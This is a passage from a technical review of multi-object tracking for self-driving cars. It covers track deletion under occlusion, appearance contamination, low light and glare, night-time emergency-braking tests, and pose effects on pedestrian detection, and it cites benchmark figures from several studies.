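The tracker also needs a rule for how long to keep a track that has no new detections. Zaech, Dai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learnable Online Graph Representations for 3D Multi-Object Tracking* that an unmatched track may belong to an object that has gone, or to one that is hidden or that the detector has missed. Later frames would often show which, but a moving car has to act before they arrive. Its tracker must therefore extrapolate the object's position from the last sighting, whereas software that processes a recording can interpolate between the sightings before and after the gap.

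A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 3.6 seconds to pass behind a van five metres long. SORT keeps the track of an undetected object for only one frame, and Deep SORT keeps it for 30, which is one second of video at 30 frames per second. Both would therefore give her a new identity when she reappears.

Keeping every track for four seconds could let the tracker recognise a pedestrian who reappears within that time. It would also keep the track of a man who has just walked into a shop. At 1.4 m/s, his predicted box would travel another 5.6 metres, and if it moved into the road, the planner might brake even though no one was there. The tracker may also match his old track to another pedestrian and give that person the wrong identity.

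A tracker can keep a track in memory without reporting it to the rest of the system. This makes ghost tracks less harmful, but it also leaves the planner with no record of a pedestrian who really is behind a van.

### How much early deletion mattered in 2021

*SimpleTrack* (Pang, Li and Wang, 2021) examined a lidar tracker's identity switches on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of self-driving car recordings made at 10 frames per second. It divided the switches into wrong associations, where a track moves from one object to another, and early terminations, where the tracker deletes a track while the object is still there and later starts a new one. Early termination caused 95% of the switches for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians. Many of these cases followed occlusion or happened where the lidar returned few points.

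One remedy uses low-confidence detections to continue existing tracks. The tracker first matches tracks to detections with confidence above a high threshold, such as 0.5. It then tries to match the remaining tracks to detections above a low threshold, such as 0.1. For example, a pedestrian's detections might score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in successive frames. With only the high threshold, the tracker finds no match in the third and fourth frames, deletes the track and starts a new one in the fifth. With both thresholds, the low-confidence detections extend the track, and the pedestrian keeps the same identity. Because these detections tend to be badly placed, the tracker uses them only as a sign that the object still exists and takes its position from the motion model.

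This reduced identity switches from 0.46 to 0.08 per hundred true boxes for vehicles and from 0.96 to 0.42 for pedestrians. Early termination still caused 88% of the remaining switches for vehicles and 72% for pedestrians. Pang and colleagues inspected these cases and found that most involved a long occlusion or an object that had left the sensors' view and returned.

These shares depend partly on the tracker's settings. The tracker deleted a track after two consecutive frames (0.2 seconds) without a match. Keeping unmatched tracks longer would have prevented some early terminations but might have caused more wrong associations.

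In a separate test on nuScenes, Pang and colleagues had the tracker also output predicted positions for tracks that matched no detection, with a lower confidence than any real detection. The share of objects found rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, and identity switches fell from 754 to 519. However, the nuScenes evaluation averages confidence over each track, so the method also benefits from lowering the scores of poor tracks.

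### Testing the remedies one at a time

Most tracking papers test a new component with their own choice of detector, settings and videos, so it is hard to tell which components help. Yang and colleagues used one detector, began with a simple tracker based on SORT, and added one type of component at a time. They generally kept a change only if it improved results on all three of their datasets: MOT17, MOT20 and DanceTrack. MOT20 is very crowded, with an average of 127 people per training image compared with 21 in MOT17, and DanceTrack shows dancers with similar clothing and irregular movements.

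Yang and colleagues also used entirely separate videos for training and validation. Researchers usually train on the first half of each video and validate on the second, so many of the same people appear in both halves. Using separate videos is a better test of how a tracker will perform in a new place, but it left a small validation set of three videos from MOT17 and two from MOT20.

The remedies for occlusion were tested with a filter that already tracked the width and height of each box separately. The table shows HOTA on a scale of 0 to 100.

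| Change | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-aware initialisation | 65.07 → 67.00 | 67.33 → 67.77 | 55.71 → 57.56 |
| Confidence-weighted updates | 67.00 → 68.09 | 67.77 → 68.03 | 57.56 → 57.92 |
| Memory of two seconds instead of one | 68.26 → 68.20 | 68.15 → 68.17 | 57.97 → 57.80 |

Occlusion-aware initialisation stops the tracker from starting a new track when an unmatched detection strongly overlaps an existing track. Such detections are often duplicates of a person the tracker is already following, and a duplicate track may later take over that person's identity. But the detection may also belong to someone just emerging from behind another person, in which case the rule delays the new track until the two boxes have separated. The overall HOTA tracking score rose, so the rule seems to have prevented more errors than it caused, but a car may need to know about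 the emerging person immediately.

Confidence-weighted updates make the Kalman filter rely less on uncertain detections. In the single-coordinate example from the first section, the detector's variance was R = 4 and the measurement's weight was K = 0.6. If a low confidence score raised R to 14, K would fall to 6 / (6 + 14) = 0.3. A badly placed box around a half-hidden pedestrian would then disturb her estimated velocity less. The benefit was clearest on MOT17. On DanceTrack, HOTA rose slightly, but IDF1 fell by about one point.

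Two other changes to the filter brought little or no improvement. The first, holding a lost object's box at a fixed height, or at a fixed height and width, left HOTA on MOT17 practically unchanged. Once the object returns, the second draws a path between the last detection and the new one and recalculates the filter's state along it. This changed HOTA by between −0.75 and +0.11 points, depending on the dataset and settings. The recalculation can correct a velocity estimate after a long gap, but only if the tracker has already matched the returning object to the right track.

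Keeping lost tracks for longer made almost no difference, perhaps because few people in these videos stayed hidden for between one and two seconds. The overlap calculation suggests that velocity error may also be a reason. After two seconds, even a modest error leaves no overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so a tracker that matches by IoU can't match the person to the track it kept.

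The Mahalanobis distance could allow such a match. It counts standard deviations, as Deep SORT's cut-off does, so the search area expands as the filter's uncertainty grows. But this unfairly favours old tracks. A detection might be 0.2 metres from a visible pedestrian's predicted position and 0.5 metres from a lost track's. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.9 metres respectively, the detection is two standard deviations from the visible pedestrian's position but only 0.6 from the lost track's, so the tracker would match it to the lost track. This may help explain why HOTA fell from 68.6 to 63.8 on MOT17, and from 58.2 to 31.8 on DanceTrack, when Yang and colleagues replaced IoU with this distance.

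Pang and colleagues used generalised IoU, which becomes negative when two boxes are apart and falls further as the gap grows. For two boxes of width w side by side, with centres a distance d apart, it equals −(d − w) / (d + w). They accepted matches above −0.5, which corresponds to d = 3w, or 1.8 metres for the pedestrian in the example. The tracker could then match her again after almost six seconds out of sight, but it could also mistake someone else up to 1.8 metres from her predicted position for her. Generalised IoU improved their lidar tracking but lowered HOTA on all three of Yang and colleagues' video datasets. A more tolerant rule is probably riskier in video, because people who stand apart on the road often overlap in the image.

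The gains in the table are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings for each experiment, and each result depends on the components they had already added. The 1.93-point gain from occlusion-aware initialisation on MOT17 is large enough to take seriously, but differences of a tenth of a point on two or three videos could easily be due to chance.

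### Estimating which objects are hidden

Besides reacting to missing or weak detections, as the methods so far do, a tracker can estimate when an object is likely to be hidden and adjust its calculations. Li and colleagues do this using only box positions. On flat ground seen from above, a nearer person's feet usually appear lower in the image. If two boxes overlap and the bottom edge of one is more than five pixels lower, their method treats the person in the lower box as the one in front. It then calculates an occlusion coefficient, O, from the share of the rear box that the front box covers, giving more weight to the rear box's centre because its edges contain more background.

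The tracker uses the coefficient to change the matching score:

S = τ(1 − O) + (1 − τ) × IoU

With τ = 0.1, the value used for MOT17, the method would correctly match Ben's detection to his own track. If O is 0.6 for Anna and 0 for Ben, his detection scores 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85 with her track and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.87 with his. Anna's track stays unmatched until she reappears.

The first term is the same for every detection a track might receive, so it affects which track goes without a detection. But if both people are detected and both tracks get a match, it can't change which detection goes to which track.

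The method also limits the effect of weak detections. It multiplies the filter's usual correction by IoU × (1 − O), where O is the fraction of the object that was occluded when it was last seen. If the IoU is 0.6 and half of the object was occluded, the correction shrinks to 30% of its usual size.

On the MOT17 test videos, these changes raised HOTA from 63.6 to 64.2 and IDF1 from 78.4 to 79.1, but MOTA fell from 80.6 to 79.6. On DanceTrack, HOTA rose from 62.2 to 63.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not model long occlusions, and that it makes matching worse when something covers the lower part of an object. The bottom edge of the visible box is then too high, so a person seems further away than they are. This is a serious weakness in driving, because parked vehicles usually hide people's legs first.

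Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection*, use a more formal approach. Their tracker gives each object a probability of existence, r, and treats a missed detection as evidence that the object has gone. How strong this evidence is depends on the probability p that the detector would have found the object if it were there. Each miss changes the odds of existence as follows:

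r / (1 − r) → (1 − p) × r / (1 − r)

On the MOT17 training videos, the detector's average probability of detecting a pedestrian, p, was 0.529. If the tracker's estimated probability that a pedestrian is still present, r, is 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1, and each missed detection multiplies them by 1 − p, or 0.471. After four misses, r falls below 0.5 and the tracker stops reporting her. If she is behind someone else and p is really 0.1, each miss multiplies the odds by only 0.9, and r takes 28 misses to fall below 0.5. With a sensible estimate of p, the tracker can therefore delete an undetected object quickly if it should be visible and slowly if it is hidden, which a fixed time limit cannot do.

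Krejčí and colleagues estimate p from the share of each pedestrian's box that nearer pedestrians don't cover. The positions of those nearer pedestrians are uncertain, and some may not exist, so the tracker averages p over the possibilities. They compared this with the same tracker using a constant p of 0.529 on three MOT17 videos from fixed cameras.

| Video | Missed boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|
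| MOT17-02 | 12,830 → 11,261 | 493 → 914 |
| MOT17-04 | 22,158 → 20,754 | 1,398 → 1,569 |
| MOT17-09 | 2,270 → 1,822 | 43 → 69 |

The tracker missed fewer people in every video, including people in plain view. False boxes increased because the tracks of hidden people lasted longer and sometimes drifted away from them. Identity switches also rose in two of the three videos. Estimating visibility makes the deletion dilemma less severe but does not eliminate ghost tracks. This version counts only other tracked pedestrians as obstacles, so it would treat someone behind a van as visible and delete her track as quickly as before.

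### How the occluder enters the stored appearance

Partial occlusion can corrupt the appearance features that a tracker could otherwise use to recognise people after their predicted positions have become useless. When a van covers half of a pedestrian, her appearance embedding usually mixes her features with the van's. Li and colleagues note that the features of the object in front can even replace those of the hidden one.

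Many trackers store a running average of an object's embeddings:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current embedding

If a tracker keeps a running average of a pedestrian's appearance embeddings and multiplies the old average by 0.9 at each frame, ten frames of partial occlusion (a third of a second at 30 frames per second) reduce the weight of her earlier appearance to 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. When she reappears in full view, her new embedding may differ too much from the average to match. If another person covered her, the average may resemble that person instead.

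Learning less from uncertain detections can make tracking worse. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives the current embedding a weight of 5% when the detector is fully confident and zero at the lowest accepted confidence. When matching people by appearance alone, this method performed worse than the ordinary average on all three datasets, with a HOTA of 65.6 compared with 68.5 on MOT17. Yang's team suspects that confidence scores add noise. The smaller updates may also have made the tracker adapt too slowly when people turned.

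Another solution is to store many separate embeddings, as Deep SORT does, so that the tracker still has clean views after an occlusion. It also keeps contaminated views, which may match the wrong person. Storing 50 embeddings worked better than using the average on MOT20 and DanceTrack but slightly worse on MOT17, and it was too slow for live video in these tests.

The tracker can also try to exclude the occluder's pixels. *Tracking the Unseen* (Mohammed, Mohammed et al., 2026) uses a network that estimates which parts of the box show the target. The network produces one embedding from the whole box and another from only the visible parts, then combines them, giving the second more weight when more of the target is hidden.

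Appearance adds less to tracking in street videos than one might expect. When Yang and colleagues combined appearance information with position, the HOTA tracking score rose from 68.62 to 68.94 on MOT17 and from 68.26 to 68.42 on MOT20. The gain was larger on DanceTrack, from 60.17 to 62.85, even though the dancers look alike. Their irregular movements make position less reliable, so even weak information about appearance can help.

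### The same problem inside query-based trackers

Trackers that carry queries from frame to frame have no separate store of embeddings, but the image features they use to update an object's query may include features from a neighbouring object. In *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking*, Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in videos of dancers and athletes, in the three frames before an identity switch.

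Inoue and colleagues found that track queries changed more abruptly before an identity switch. On DanceTrack, the average size of the change between frames was 2.88 before a switch and 1.24 at other times. An abrupt change might mean only that a dancer had jumped or turned, so they also measured its direction. Before a switch, the updates pointed more strongly towards the queries of other people in the scene. When the tracker was already following the other person involved in the switch, that person was nearly always among the five whose boxes overlapped most with the target's.

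The correction subtracts part of the update that points towards overlapping neighbours and limits the size of the subtraction. It needs no retraining and adds about one millisecond per frame. Across nine combinations of tracker and dataset, it raised HOTA by 0.08 to 0.91 points, and by 0.38 on average. In separate validation tests, it raised HOTA by 0.71 points on average. Reversing the correction in those tests lowered HOTA by 0.91, and corrections of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that contamination from neighbours causes some identity switches. The small gain suggests that most errors have other causes, or that the correction removes only part of the contamination. It can't help with a person whose track the software has already deleted.

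### Long and complete occlusion

Most of these improvements come from brief or partial occlusion, when the detector still finds part of the object or loses it only for a moment. A person fully hidden for several seconds produces no weak detections to extend the track and no uncertain boxes to down-weight. Consistent with this, Pang and colleagues found that weak detections prevented most early terminations and that the remaining failures mainly followed long occlusions and returns to view.

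Mohammed and colleagues provide one of the few tests with long, complete occlusion. Their dataset contains 64 short videos of soldiers, taken from films and websites or made with AI video generators. The soldiers stay fully hidden for 111 to 183 frames, or about 7 to 12 seconds at 15 frames per second. After 30 hidden frames, the tracker stops requiring any overlap with the predicted box and matches by appearance alone. It stops searching after 150 frames, so it cannot recover soldiers who stay hidden longer than that.

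The tracker reached a MOTA of 0.734 and an IDF1 of 0.729, which were 14% and 6% higher than the scores of OccluTrack, an earlier tracker designed for occlusion. Recovery after a long gap is therefore possible in some conditions, but the result is weak evidence for street traffic because the dataset is small and contains only one class of target. The videos also average 140 frames, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of up to 183 frames.

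Matching by appearance alone is much riskier in a group of similar-looking people. When Yang and colleagues matched this way on DanceTrack, using a running average, HOTA was 31.6, about half the score they obtained from position alone. A pedestrian hidden for ten seconds may have walked 14 metres, so on a busy pavement there may be many possible matches.

For a self-driving car, recognizing a pedestrian as the same person after she passes behind a van may matter less than planning for the possibility that someone is there. Krejčí and colleagues' approach suits this purpose better than a longer search for a match, because it can keep a hidden person's probability of existence high while her position becomes less certain. To do this in traffic, it would have to count vehicles and walls as obstacles and run much faster than the 1.3 to 2.2 frames per second it processed on a laptop.

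## How do darkness, glare and changing light cause errors?

A pedestrian in plain view can disappear from a camera image if the camera receives too little light, too much, or an amount it has not yet adjusted to. The detector then misses her, and the tracker has the same problem as when she walks behind a van. Even when the detector does find her, poor light changes how she looks, which makes it harder to match her to her track by appearance.

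### Too little light

A camera pixel counts particles of light (photons) during each exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by about √N. Suppose a wall sends 10,000 photons to each pixel and a pedestrian's slightly paler coat sends 11,000. The difference of 1,000 is ten times the random variation of about 100. With a hundredth of the light, the wall sends 100 and the coat 110, and the difference of 10 is no larger than the random variation. The sensor's electronics add more noise. Raising the gain brightens the image but amplifies the random variation in the photon count as much as the signal.

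A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves across the image. In the previous section's example, a turning car shifted a pedestrian's image by 176 pixels per second. At that speed, a 10-millisecond exposure blurs her outline by about 2 pixels, and a 50-millisecond exposure blurs it by about 9, almost a third of her 30-pixel width.

Long exposures can also reduce the frame rate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*DarkDriving*, 2026) drove the same routes by day and by night, and slowed their camera from 10 frames per second to 6 at night to allow longer exposures. At those rates, a pedestrian crossing 20 metres away at 1.4 m/s would move 7 pixels between frames by day and 12 by night. The IoU between the pedestrian's bounding boxes in successive frames would fall from 0.62 to 0.44. The lower overlap matters most for a new track, which has no velocity estimate yet.

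### Glare and shadow

Each pixel can also record only a limited number of photons. If the limit is 20,000 and strong sunlight sends 40,000 from the wall and 44,000 from the coat, both pixels record 20,000 and the coat looks the same as the wall. No later processing can recover the difference. Cutting the exposure to a tenth brings the counts down to 4,000 and 4,400, but a pixel that would have collected 100 photons from a person in deep shade now collects only 10.

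A low sun or oncoming headlights can also hide objects in parts of the image that are not saturated, because light scattered by the lens or a dirty windscreen spreads a haze over the picture. If the haze adds 5,000 photons to each of two pixels that would have received 100 and 110, they still differ by 10 photons, but the random variation in each count rises from about 10 photons to about 71.

A hard shadow creates strong edges that don't belong to any object. When a pedestrian's legs are in sunlight and her upper body is in shade, the line across her waist may be sharper than her outline against the background. The detector may then draw a box around only her legs. The edge of a shadow on the road can also cause a false alarm.

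### Sudden changes

Automatic exposure control uses the brightness of earlier frames to set the exposure for the next one, so it always lags behind a sudden change. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel, the scene outside is 64 times as bright, and the camera can halve its exposure once per frame. The first six frames will be overexposed. At 20 frames per second, they last 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 90 km/h travels 7.5 metres. If the detector finds nothing in those frames, SORT loses every track. When a car enters a tunnel, the first frames are too dark instead.

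### Why the same change hurts twice

A change in light can also shift a person's appearance embedding. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. Anna's is (1, 0) in sunlight and becomes (0.6, 0.8) when she steps into shade. Ben is already in the shade, and his is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine distance from Anna's new embedding to her stored one is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The distance to Ben's is 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04, so a tracker that relies on appearance would match her detection to Ben's track.

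The two effects reinforce each other because missed detections make the predicted position less reliable, so the tracker has to rely more on appearance to reconnect a person with her track. Deep SORT's 100 stored embeddings help only if they include an earlier view of Anna in shade.

### The same scene in good and poor light

Night recordings usually differ from day recordings in more than lighting. They may contain less traffic or more rain, or come from a different camera position. Two of MOT16's night videos, for example, show a crowded street from above.

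*Multi-Object Tracking in the Dark* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a beam splitter to send the same view to two identical cameras. A dark filter in front of one camera produces a low-light copy of each video. Both cameras recorded at 20 frames per second with 10-millisecond exposures. Annotators labelled the bright version, and the same boxes applied to the dark one. The dataset, LMOT, contains 26 paired videos of city streets and six videos recorded at night.

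They trained a detector called YOLOX on different versions of the videos and measured its average precision, counting a detection as correct at an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Training images | Tested in good light | Tested in low light |
|---|---|---|
| Well-lit only | 65.5 | 6.6 |
| Low-light only | 40.8 | 30.3 |
| Both | 49.1 | 32.2 |

Adding dark training images raised the low-light score from 6.6 to 32.2, so much of the initial loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with such images. The remaining gap to 65.5 is probably due to information lost in the dark images. Adding dark images also lowered the detector's score in good light by 16 points.

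To test association alone, Wang, Ma and colleagues gave the tracker perfect hand-drawn boxes. When it matched by appearance only, HOTA was 87.3 in good light and 53.8 in low light. Embeddings of different objects were closer together in the dark, so the tracker confused the objects more easily. Matching by motion alone gave 86.1, and adding appearance in low light reduced this to 83.4. Trackers might therefore work better at night without appearance matching, although motion matching would also be less reliable with real detections, which are less accurate in the dark than hand-drawn boxes.

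The filter dims the whole scene evenly, while a real street at night has headlights, lamps and black areas between them. The filter also seems to produce harder conditions than the real nights in the dataset. With OC-SORT, a refinement of SORT, training on well-lit video alone gave a HOTA of 13.8 on filtered video and 28.0 on the six real night videos. Training that included dark video gave 28.9 and 34.6.

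In *CRTrack*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect when they used software to darken MOT17 videos and add blur and noise. A detector trained in normal light had an average precision of 73.6 on these images, compared with 79.1 for one trained on darkened images. The size of the loss evidently depends on how dark the images are and how researchers darken them.

Low-confidence detections also helped more when the detector had not been trained on dark images. ByteTrack, which uses them as well as high-confidence ones, beat SORT by 4.4 HOTA points with the normal-light detector and by 2.3 with the one trained on dark images. This suggests that the normal-light detector still detected many people in the dark but gave them low confidence scores.

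These datasets isolate low light much better than glare, hard shadow or sudden changes in lighting. DarkDriving's 12 lighting conditions include oncoming high beams and backlighting, but its detection scores combine all 12.

### Does a clearer image help?

Image enhancement uses a neural network to brighten a dark image and remove noise before the detector processes it. DarkDriving is well suited to testing enhancement because it contains 9,538 pairs of day and night images from a closed test site, with both images in each pair taken within a few centimetres of the same position. The table shows how three enhancers affected the detection of cars at night. The first column of scores gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as an image gets closer, pixel by pixel, to the matching daytime photograph. The other two give average precision for a general-purpose detector and for the same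 detector after further training on DarkDriving's daytime images.

| Image given to the detector | Similarity to day image (dB) | General detector | Detector tuned on day images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original night image | 6.6 | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| LLFormer | 23.0 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Retinexformer | 23.7 | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| SNR-Aware | 28.6 | 36.3 | 55.0 |

LLFormer and Retinexformer made the images much more like daytime photographs but roughly halved the general detector's score. An enhancer can smooth away a distant car's faint edges along with the noise, or add false texture. Wang, Yang and colleagues also shrank the images to 512 × 512 pixels for enhancement, which may explain part of the drop.

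SNR-Aware helped both detectors, especially the one tuned on daytime images, because it made night images look like daytime ones. The jump from 16.6 to 55.0 probably overstates the benefit on new roads. The training and test sets include images from the same drives, so the enhancer had probably been trained on the streets and parked cars it was tested on. On night recordings from nuScenes, SNR-Aware raised a camera-only detector's average precision only from 13.4 to 14.8. An enhancer trained on nuScenes raised it to 17.6, but also increased the average error in an object's direction from 0.96 to 1.11 radians (55 to 64 degrees), which could cause errors in any forecast that uses the direction.

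Enhancing night video can make tracking worse, even if the images look better to people. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested four enhancers with a detector trained on both enhanced and well-lit video. On the filtered videos, two enhancers slightly raised HOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy, and two lowered it. On the real night videos, all four scored lower (31.2 to 33.6) than the 34.6 achieved without enhancement. One also needed 11 times as much computation.

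The paper's own method, LTrack, trains the detector to produce similar features from a dark image and its bright counterpart, and filters out fine-grained noise inside the network, rather than restoring the image first. This raised HOTA on real night video to 35.1, only half a point above the baseline, with about 1% more computation.

### Training on dark or artificial images

Real night footage is hard to label because annotators can't see everything in it. Darkening labelled daytime videos with software takes less work. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained LTrack on two kinds of artificially darkened video and tested it on real night footage. HOTA was 29.9 and 30.4, compared with 35.1 after training on video from the paired cameras. The artificial data led to worse detection but slightly better association.

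Image generators do not necessarily solve this problem. When Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to turn daytime street scenes into night scenes, small pedestrians disappeared, so the original labels no longer matched the images. They chose simpler adjustments to brightness, contrast, blur and noise instead.

Zhao and colleagues also used 6,264 unlabelled frames of real low-light scenes. One copy of the detector, the "teacher", labels these frames, and a second copy, the "student", learns to find the same people after software has darkened the frames further. Together with other improvements to training, this raised SORT's HOTA on the darkened MOT17 videos from 58.1 to 59.9. The real night footage had no hand-drawn labels, so they could show examples of better tracking there but could not measure the improvement.

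The best mixture of clean and degraded training video is uncertain. *VSD-MOT* (Du, 2026) trained a tracker on street videos degraded with blur, noise and lower resolution, which are common effects of poor light but not darkness itself. Training only on clean videos gave a HOTA of 48.9 on degraded video and 69.5 on clean video. When two-thirds of the training videos were degraded, the scores rose to 58.6 and 70.8. The detection part of the score on clean video fell from 78.4 to 72.6, much as it did in LMOT, but better association made up for it. An equal mixture scored only 65.4 on clean video, which is hard to explain except by chance variation between training runs.

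### Sensors for difficult light

A high-dynamic-range camera can combine a long exposure for dark areas with a short one for bright areas. This helps with glare and tunnel exits, where there is plenty of light but one exposure can't capture the full range of brightness. It can't add light to an unlit road, and objects that move between the two exposures can leave a double outline. On LMOT's filtered videos, a detector designed for high-dynamic-range scenes scored a HOTA of 26.1, while an ordinary detector with the same tracker scored 28.1, so a method designed for high contrast may not help in darkness.

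The pixels in an event camera don't share an exposure. Each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes by a certain proportion, so the camera can respond quickly in both bright and dark areas. *TUMTraf EMOT* (2025) concludes that event data alone can support tracking of vehicles and pedestrians in difficult conditions. The main weakness of event cameras is that a stationary object produces almost no signal when the camera is also still, as when a car waits at a crossing.

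Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so their measurements change little at night or when a car leaves a tunnel. But dark clothing returns a weaker lidar signal, bright sunlight adds noise, and fog scatters the pulses. Lidar also records no colour for an appearance embedding to use. Radar works better in fog, but its low resolution makes it hard to tell a pedestrian from other small objects.

In DarkDriving's nuScenes tests, a detector that combined cameras with radar had an average precision of 43.5 at night, compared with 13.4 for a camera-only detector. Both were trained only on daytime data. They are different models, so radar may not account for the whole gap.

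Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. For *Dynamic-Dark SLAM*, Sakai, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) placed a thermal camera beside a phone camera and filmed four people indoors. A tracker trained on colour images had a multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) of 99.8 on colour video in good light but 26.3 on thermal video. A thermal tracker trained with the colour tracker's output as labels reached 89.4. Choosing the more confident of the two trackers' results for each person in the thermal video did not help, and raised identity switches from 19 to 119.

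The thermal scores come from well-lit scenes because Sakai and colleagues found the dark footage too difficult to label by hand. They assumed the scores would also hold in the dark because room lighting hardly affected the thermal images. That is plausible indoors, but thermal detection is harder on a street, where a pedestrian on a hot day may be about as warm as the road behind her. Their thermal camera also had only 160 × 120 pixels, too few to show much of a distant person. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared radiation these cameras detect, so a car's thermal camera can't sit behind the windscreen.

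### Emergency braking at night

Crash statistics suggest that poor light reduces the benefit of automatic emergency braking. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared cars with and without pedestrian braking. According to *Automatic Emergency Braking With Pedestrian Detection Tested*, the system reduced the chance of hitting a pedestrian by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. It also made no difference where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, and unlit roads often have high speed limits, so speed may explain part of the result on unlit roads.

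Track tests can keep the speed constant. The American Automobile Association drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting at night. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the number of runs out of five in which each car avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
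|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Together, the cars avoided the dummy in 18 of 20 daytime runs and 12 of 20 night runs with ordinary clothing. In 2019, older versions of the same models hit it in all 16 night runs. Night braking has clearly improved, though with only five runs per condition, a difference of one or two runs may be due to chance.

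The tests recorded the whole system's response, so they can't fully separate a missed detection from a late decision to brake, though the warnings give some indication. By day, the Accord warned the driver 17 to 18 metres from the dummy. At night, it gave no warning in two runs and warned at 7 to 11 metres in the other three. Stopping from 40 km/h under full braking takes about 6.3 metres, but in one run the Accord began to brake at 5.9 metres and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

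High-visibility clothing contains retroreflective material, which sends headlight beams back towards the car. This helps human drivers, but in a camera image it can turn a person into a few bright patches on a dark background. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs with a dummy in four outfits under three levels of street lighting. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 never slowed down, at any lighting level, when the dummy wore black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. More street lighting did help both cars when the dummy wore plain black clothing. In those trials, the Mazda shed an average of 30% of its speed without street lighting and 84% under the brightest lamps.

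The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only 2% of its trials. It uses two cameras, while the Honda and Mazda also have radar. Radar still detects a person in reflective clothing, but that may not be enough if the software needs the camera to confirm that the object is a pedestrian.

The German motoring club ADAC found a similar weakness in six current cars (ecomento, *ADAC-Studie*, 2026). All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but almost all failed when it wore the reflective workwear of road crews and rescue workers. They also recognised a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes CLA coped when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. ADAC tested each car at the highest speed at which it could avoid the dummy without reflective clothing, so even a slight delay could cause a collision, and the results can't be used to rank the cars.

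ADAC did not establish the cause but suspects that the software misclassifies the person. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* adds that low-placed reflectors may be responsible. According to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, the test included both camera-only cars and cars with radar, so the sensor type alone doesn't explain the failures. The same article notes that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tests pedestrian braking at night but doesn't vary the clothing. ADAC still recommends reflective clothing because its benefit with human drivers outweighs the risk that it interferes with automatic braking.

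An earlier ADAC test covered glare in an indoor hall that can simulate a low, dazzling sun, fog and heavy rain. Origo's *Ködben, esőben szenvednek a gyalogosfelismerők* (2026) reports that no car completed the test without errors. A Nio with lidar performed poorly in dense fog. A camera-only Tesla recognised the pedestrian dummy in every condition but several times did not react. The Mercedes CLA did best overall, but in one run it recognised the dummy, began to brake, then released the brakes and ran it over.

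## Why do changes of pose and shape disturb detection and tracking?

A tracker such as SORT follows a pedestrian by the position and size of her bounding box, so it can lose her when she crouches or falls, even in plain view and good light. The detector can also miss her if its training images contain few people in that posture. The evidence for these effects is weaker than for occlusion or lighting, because most results come from comparing different people in different videos.

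### The walking stride

A walking pedestrian seen from the side is widest when her legs are furthest apart and narrowest when one leg passes the other. Milan, Leal-Taixé and colleagues (2016) told the annotators of *MOT16* to draw each box tightly around the whole body, so the width of a side-view box rises and falls with the stride, while that of a front-view box stays nearly constant.

Suppose her box widens from 0.5 to 0.9 metres in about a quarter of a second, while its height and centre stay the same. The narrow box lies entirely inside the wide one, so their IoU is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. At 30 frames per second, the widening takes seven or eight frames, and the IoU between neighbouring frames stays near 0.9. At 10 frames per second, that IoU can drop to about 0.75.

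Even an IoU of 0.56 is usually enough for a match. *BoT-SORT* (Aharon, Orfaig and Bobrovsky, 2022), a refinement of SORT, rejected only pairs with a similarity below 0.2. The stride becomes a problem when someone else is close. Suppose a man of the same height steps into view 0.1 metres to the side of her predicted position, with a box 0.5 metres wide. His box has an IoU of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 with her predicted box, compared with 0.56 for her own widened box. If the detector keeps both boxes and he has no track yet, the tracker assigns her track to him.

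Detectors find people in mid-stride more reliably than people standing still. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, with a confidence cut-off of 25%, detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent. They also missed people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. Rarity can't explain the elbow result, because straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones in the dataset. Limbs that stick out may make a person's outline more distinctive. The differences remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so they don't come only from small, distant figures.

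The direction a person faces also affects detection. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car is usually seen from the side.

### Three ways to store a box's shape

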